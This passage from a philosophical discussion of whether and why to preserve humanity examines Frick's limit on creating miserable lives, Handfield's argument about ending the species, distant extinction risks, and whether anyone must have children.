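This solution is incomplete. Many people who see no reason to add happy people to the world still believe that, if there will be people in the future anyway, we should prefer that they be better off. Shiller's argument depends on a belief of this kind, so a conservative who thinks the reason to preserve humanity is modest must also hold that our reason to improve future lives grows more slowly than the number of those lives.

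### When the lives to come would be bad

Frick accepts that the reason to sustain humanity can be defeated if future people would have lives not worth living. Even if humanity is worth preserving, creating people whose lives will be miserable is a terrible way to preserve it.

A proportional margin fits this limit better than a fixed one. Suppose the alternative to the human future is an empty world worth 0. Under a fixed margin of 600,000, we should continue humanity even if its future would be worth −500,000, because ending it would gain less than the margin. A proportional margin shrinks as the human future gets worse and reaches 0 when that future is worth 0. It has to stay at 0 for worse futures, since a negative margin would favour replacing a bad future with an even worse one.

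A future that is bad only for a while is harder to judge. Suppose the next 10 generations would each contain a billion people with lives not worth living, after which humanity would recover and 10^16 people would have good lives. Someone who adds up lives might accept the bad lives for the sake of the good ones. The conservative reason doesn't grow with the number of good lives that follow, so the 10 billion bad lives can outweigh it much more easily. Conservatives might therefore let humanity end in a case where people who add up lives would insist that it continue.

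### Handfield on ending the species

Handfield thinks there will probably come a time when it would be better for humanity to end. He divides each generation's well-being into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. If there are n generations, the well-being of generation i is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n),

where p_i stands for its private goods and s_i(n) for its shared goods.

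The last generation usually loses most of its shared goods, so its members would be better off if another generation followed. The new generation might then suffer the same loss, but its members could not complain that continuing the species made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Handfield considers this benefit to the last generation the most powerful reason to prolong the species. He calls the reason partial because it has special force for the people whose projects are at stake, though he accepts that a benevolent observer would also give it some weight.

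Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 6, but conditions are about to become so harsh that every later generation would have private goods worth −9. Each generation also gets shared goods worth 4 if another follows it.

| Further generations | Present generation | First further generation | Second further generation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | | | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | −9 | | 1 |
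| 2 | 10 | −5 | −9 | −4 |

Each generation gains 4 units by having another follow it, but each new generation lowers the sum by 5. Handfield doesn't assume that we can add up well-being like this. He needs only the weaker claim that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it would be badly enough off.

Handfield doesn't think that 10 or 20 bad generations would be enough to justify ending the species, because later ones might flourish. But the Sun will engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and even people who had moved to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. At some point, all the lives still to come would be wretched. The people alive then would have partial reasons to continue and an impartial reason to stop, and Handfield warns that their attachments might keep them from seeing that it was time to stop.

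Handfield accepts that Cohen's conservatism could give these people a further reason to continue. He expects the impartial reasons to far outweigh it, because they will become much stronger in the distant future while the conservative reason will not. Given Frick's limit, conservatives can agree. The argument gives nobody a reason to end humanity while later generations can still expect good lives.

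The partial reason also gives less support to the human future than one might expect. On Handfield's account, we can get shared goods from later beings of another species if their achievements have enough cultural continuity with ours. Successors who carried on our projects could therefore provide much of what the last human generation would otherwise lose.

Handfield doubts that preserving valuable objects matters much once people are gone. He imagines that a meteorite strike will kill everyone, but that the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for a time if one person suffered something like a hard kick in the shins. He finds it extremely difficult to believe that saving the collection would be worth the pain. Many art lovers would probably disagree. But anyone who shares his view should think that Cohen's reason to preserve paintings is very weak, because that reason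 isn't supposed to depend on anyone being there to see them. There might still be a much stronger reason to preserve humanity than to preserve its paintings, but conservatives would have to explain why.

### Risks centuries away

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will kill everyone in 300 years unless people now alive deflect it. Because humanity already exists, a reason to keep it in existence is also a reason to deflect the asteroid, even though nobody now alive will be there when it arrives. Quigley considers a harder case, in which a valuable thing doesn't exist yet but certainly will. If we could act now to prevent its destruction in the distant future, a conservative should apparently want us to do so, though the simplest version of Cohen's principle covers only what already exists.

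The reason may get weaker as humanity changes. If each generation keeps 99% of the features that matter, as in the earlier example, people in 300 years will still have 89% of ours, and the reason to protect them from the asteroid will be almost as strong as if it were due next year. People in 10,000 years will have only about 2%. A conservative who wants to preserve humanity roughly as it is now therefore has good reason to prevent disasters in the next few centuries, but much less reason to prevent those in the distant future.

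Conservatives could avoid this result by extending their concern to valuable things that will exist whatever we choose, as Cohen was willing to do. They could then value that later form of humanity for what it will be. People who add up future lives don't need this extension, because they count good lives equally, no matter when people live them or how little those people resemble us.

### Whether anyone must have children

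Humanity can't survive unless some people have children, but this doesn't currently put much pressure on anyone to have them. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, the population would take 24 generations, or about 600 years, to fall from 8 billion to 8 million. In the meantime, governments could make it easier for people who want children to have them.

If a plague left only 1,000 people, however, and most of them didn't want children, humanity's survival might depend on what a few individuals decided. Each of them would then have a significant reason to have a child. But pregnancy is long, painful and sometimes dangerous, so having a child would be like volunteering for a risky rescue. A person can have good reason to do that without anyone being entitled to force her.

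Raising the weight of the conservative reason wouldn't change this. Under the invented figure above, a generation should be willing to give up as much as half its well-being to prevent certain extinction, and a pregnancy would reduce most women's well-being by much less than that. But the figure is about what the generation has reason to do together, and it doesn't settle what anyone may demand of a particular woman. Similarly, nobody may take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even though saving a stranger's life is a strong reason to donate one.

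The survivors would be having children partly for humanity's sake, which need not be objectionable if they would love the child and the child could expect a good life. If the child could expect only a miserable life, Frick's limit would apply just as it would to a whole generation.

### An expensive taste

Critics object that conservatism sacrifices value, and Cohen admitted this when he called it an expensive taste. But this counts against conservatism only if we should always produce as much value as possible, which conservatives deny. Many people accept other reasons that can require sacrificing value. For example, they think someone should keep a promise to a dying friend even if breaking it would do slightly more good.

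Conservatives can also adopt the margin rule, under which we never give up more value than the margin to keep a thing. With a margin of 15%, we would forgo a gain of at most 150,000 units to keep a humanity whose future was worth 1,000,000.

Whether this sacrifice is fair depends partly on who bears it. If people decide not to create successors whose future would be 5% better than ours, the world contains 50,000 fewer units of good than it could have, but nobody is deprived of anything. The complaint is more serious when existing people bear the loss, as they do in the programme that takes 1% of everyone's well-being. Some of them may not care whether humanity survives. It can be reasonable to make them contribute anyway, as governments make people who never visit museums help fund museums, but a government that took half of everyone's income for this purpose would be asking far too much.
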